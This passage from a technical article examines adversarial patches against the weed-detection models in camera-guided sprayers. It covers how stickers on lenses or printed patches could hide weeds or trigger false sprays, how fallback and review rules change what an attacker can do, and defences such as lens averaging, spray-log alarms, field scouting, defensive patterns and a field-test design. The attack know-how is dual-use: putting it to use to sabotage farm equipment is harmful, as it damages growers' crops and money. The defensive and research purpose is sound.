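If ordinary differences between farms can lower the figure to 78%, a deliberate attack could lower it much further, because the attacker chooses a pattern that produces scores unlike those in the calibration set. If a patch reduces the probability of "weed" to 0.02, the score is 0.98 and "weed" is left out of the prediction set. The set may then contain only "corn", which looks like a confident prediction. If this happened to 5% of the weeds, coverage over the whole field would fall only from 90% to 85.5%, but every weed the attacker chose would escape.

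The lenient rule also makes it harder to hide a weed and easier to create a false one. In the example with a threshold of 0.85, an attacker hiding a weed must push its probability below 0.15, whereas under the usual rule the attacker only has to make another label more probable. A false weed needs a probability of only 0.15 to open the nozzle.

### Spray, skip or ask

John Deere's sprayers have a fallback mode for machine faults. According to Sprayers101, on the 2021 model it starts if the boom leaves its height range, a nozzle moves too fast, or a light, sensor or processor fails. Koenig Equipment's *John Deere See & Spray*, a dealer's guide, says the operator can choose whether the sprayer then stops spraying or sprays everything, and that spraying everything is generally preferred. A patch that makes the model confidently wrong wouldn't trigger the fallback, because it causes none of these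 faults.

Conformal sets could trigger a fallback when the model's prediction is uncertain. In the first test's results for 1,000 tiles of ground, 290 tiles contain weeds. "Weed" is the only label in the set for 245 tiles, of which 203 contain weeds. The set contains both "weed" and another label for 169 tiles, of which 58 contain weeds. The set omits "weed" for the remaining 586 tiles, of which 29 contain weeds.

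Suppose each tile covers 1 m², the crop tolerates the herbicide, herbicide costs 1 cent per tile and a missed weedy tile costs 5 cents in lost yield. Rahimi Azghadi and colleagues' annotators labelled about 2,000 tiles an hour, so a person paid $30 an hour would cost 1.5 cents per tile. The example also assumes that this person labels every tile correctly.

| Rule for the 169 unsure tiles | Herbicide | Lost yield | Reviewer | Total |
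|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spray | $4.14 | $1.45 | none | $5.59 |
| Skip | $2.45 | $4.35 | none | $6.80 |
| Ask a person | $3.03 | $1.45 | $2.54 | $7.02 |

Spraying all 1,000 tiles would cost $10. Spraying the unsure tiles is cheaper than skipping them if a missed weedy tile costs more than about 2.9 cents. Asking is cheaper than spraying only if a wasted spray costs more than about 2.3 cents, which it easily could if the herbicide kills the crop.

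An attacker could exploit each rule differently. Suppose they can make the model unsure about another 50 tiles. If the machine sprays when unsure, they can waste 50 cents of herbicide on clean ground. If it skips when unsure, they can target tiles it would have sprayed, and the farmer loses $2.00, net of the herbicide saved. The skip rule therefore makes it easier to keep weeds alive, because the attacker only has to create doubt. Under the other two rules, they have to make the model rule out "weed".

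If the machine sends uncertain tiles to a person, reviewing 50 extra tiles costs 75 cents, but time is the larger problem. Even without an attack, a hectare produces 1,690 uncertain tiles, or 51 minutes of work. Sprayers101's *Ecorobotix's ARA Sprayer* gives the company's figure of 2.8 to 3.2 hectares an hour for the ARA, and at that speed the tiles would keep two or three reviewers busy. A lens sticker that made every tile uncertain could create five hours of work per hectare, and the reviewers would probably start approving images without looking.

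A workable compromise is to spray low-confidence tiles immediately and have a person check a small sample of their images that evening. This wouldn't save any herbicide, but the person might notice a printed pattern. Human review takes much less work for a phone app, because an agronomist has only one photograph to check.

Sprayers101 describes a mode on the WEEDit sprayer that applies a reduced dose to the whole field and the full dose where it detects a weed. In this mode, hiding a small weed with a patch would achieve little, but a large hidden weed could survive the reduced dose.

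An attacker could also exploit crop protection zones. The ARA can leave up to 16 cm around each crop plant unsprayed. If it mistook a patch 4 cm across for a crop plant, then at the maximum setting it would spare every weed within 18 cm of the patch's centre, an area of about 0.1 m². With the 4 cm zone in the company's brochure, the area would be about a ninth as large.

### Checking the lens and the records

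A clean lens is the simplest defence against a sticker on the camera, the attack that affects the most ground. Leonida (2026), in *John Deere Unveils See & Spray Gen 2 for Precision Weed Control*, reports that the newer John Deere system places its camera centrally to reduce dust. Operators can also check on the display that every camera shows green, but a working camera with a sticker on it would presumably show green too.

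Koenig Equipment describes a more useful tool, a live view that marks detected weeds in blue and crop in green. Before starting, an operator could hold the same potted weed under each camera and check whether the view marks it in blue. The weed should be the species that matters most on that farm, because a sticker might hide only one species.

Software could look for stickers on the lens by averaging a few thousand frames. The ground changes from frame to frame and averages out to a nearly even colour, while a mark on the lens stays in place. If the average red value is 0.40, a red spot with an opacity of 0.3 raises it locally to 0.7 × 0.40 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.58, which is easy to detect. Ordinary dirt would also set off this alarm, but the remedy in both cases is to clean the lens.

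Spray records offer another check. AutoWeed logs the place and duration of every nozzle opening, and according to John Deere's *See & Spray*, the company's newest sprayers will record field data on every pass from 2027. An alarm could compare the weed counts from neighbouring cameras. If each camera normally finds weeds in 290 of 1,000 tiles, a sticker that hid 42% of them from one camera would lower its count to about 168. Chance alone would rarely change the count by more than 30. Because weeds grow in clumps, counts can also differ when no lens has a sticker, so the alarm should compare them over long passes.

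Twenty patches scattered over a hectare would change the count by at most 20 in 2,900, too little for such an alarm to detect. The software draws the weed maps from the model's own detections, so ground where a patch has hidden the weeds appears clean on the map.

Someone therefore has to check the field independently. In the AutoWeed trials, drones photographed the plots before spraying and again 6 to 14 days later, and people counted the surviving weeds. A farmer could instead walk to 50 random spots of 1 m² and look for surviving weeds. If one lens on a 13-row sprayer had a sticker on it, the chance that at least one spot lay in that lens's strip would be 98%. But with twenty patches in a hectare, the chance of checking at least one affected place would be under 10%.

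### Patterns that help the model

A printed pattern can also make an object easier to recognise. *Defensive Patches for Robust Recognition in the Physical World* (2022) describes a frame that fits around a traffic sign without covering it. The method repeatedly adjusts the frame's colours, as an attack does with a patch, but to make the correct label more likely. It uses four models at once so that the frame also works on other models.

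The team printed frames for three kinds of sign and photographed each from three distances and three angles. With an adversarial patch stuck on the sign, the model recognised it in 8 of 27 photographs without a frame and 17 of 27 with one. With an earlier kind of helpful pattern, it also recognised only 8, so adding just any border wasn't enough. The test was small and the model was weak, recognising only 16 of 27 even when there was no patch. In a separate digital test on everyday images, the team altered framed pictures step by step until the model gave a wrong label, which took more steps on average than without the frame. The paper reports no printed version of this attack.

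Printing a pattern on an object to help a model recognise it suits traffic signs because a stop sign's correct label never changes. A grower could print a pattern on pots or plant collars that made the model more likely to classify a plant as a crop, but anyone could copy the pattern and lay it beside weeds. In disease detection, a pattern that made the model more likely to classify a plant as healthy would keep doing so after the plant fell ill.

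### A field test that someone could run

A manufacturer or university group could test a patch on a working sprayer in a few days. The design below uses 60 weeds, water instead of herbicide, and a crop the testers own.

1. Compute the patch and fix the model version, detection threshold and definition of success before the first pass.
2. Mark 60 weeds of one species and clear all other weeds within 2 m. AutoWeed sprays about a metre of ground for each detection, so a neighbouring weed could open the nozzle and hide a miss.
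3. Divide the weeds at random into three groups. One gets no sticker, one gets the computed patch, and one gets the same patch cut into squares and shuffled, printed on the same paper. Put both kinds of sticker in the same position relative to the weed.
4. Drive over all the weeds, then rotate the treatments and repeat until every weed has had all three.
5. Do this in full sun, under cloud and at night with lamps, at 4 and 8 km/h. That makes six conditions and 18 passes. If the machine has a hood, repeat some passes with it removed.
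6. Put water-sensitive paper beside each weed to show whether spray reached it, and compare the result with the nozzle log. Save the raw images, the exposure settings and a light reading.

Each encounter, meaning one weed in one pass, counts once, however many frames the camera takes. Each condition gives 60 encounters per treatment. If the sprayer missed 10% of the weeds with the shuffled pattern and 30% with the computed patch, a test of this size would detect the difference about four times in five. The 18 encounters with each weed aren't independent, so an analysis that combines the conditions has to treat the weed as the unit of analysis.

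The group can use the same passes to test whether the patches cause false weed detections by laying them on bare soil at another 60 marked spots. One control there should be an ordinary photograph of the weed.
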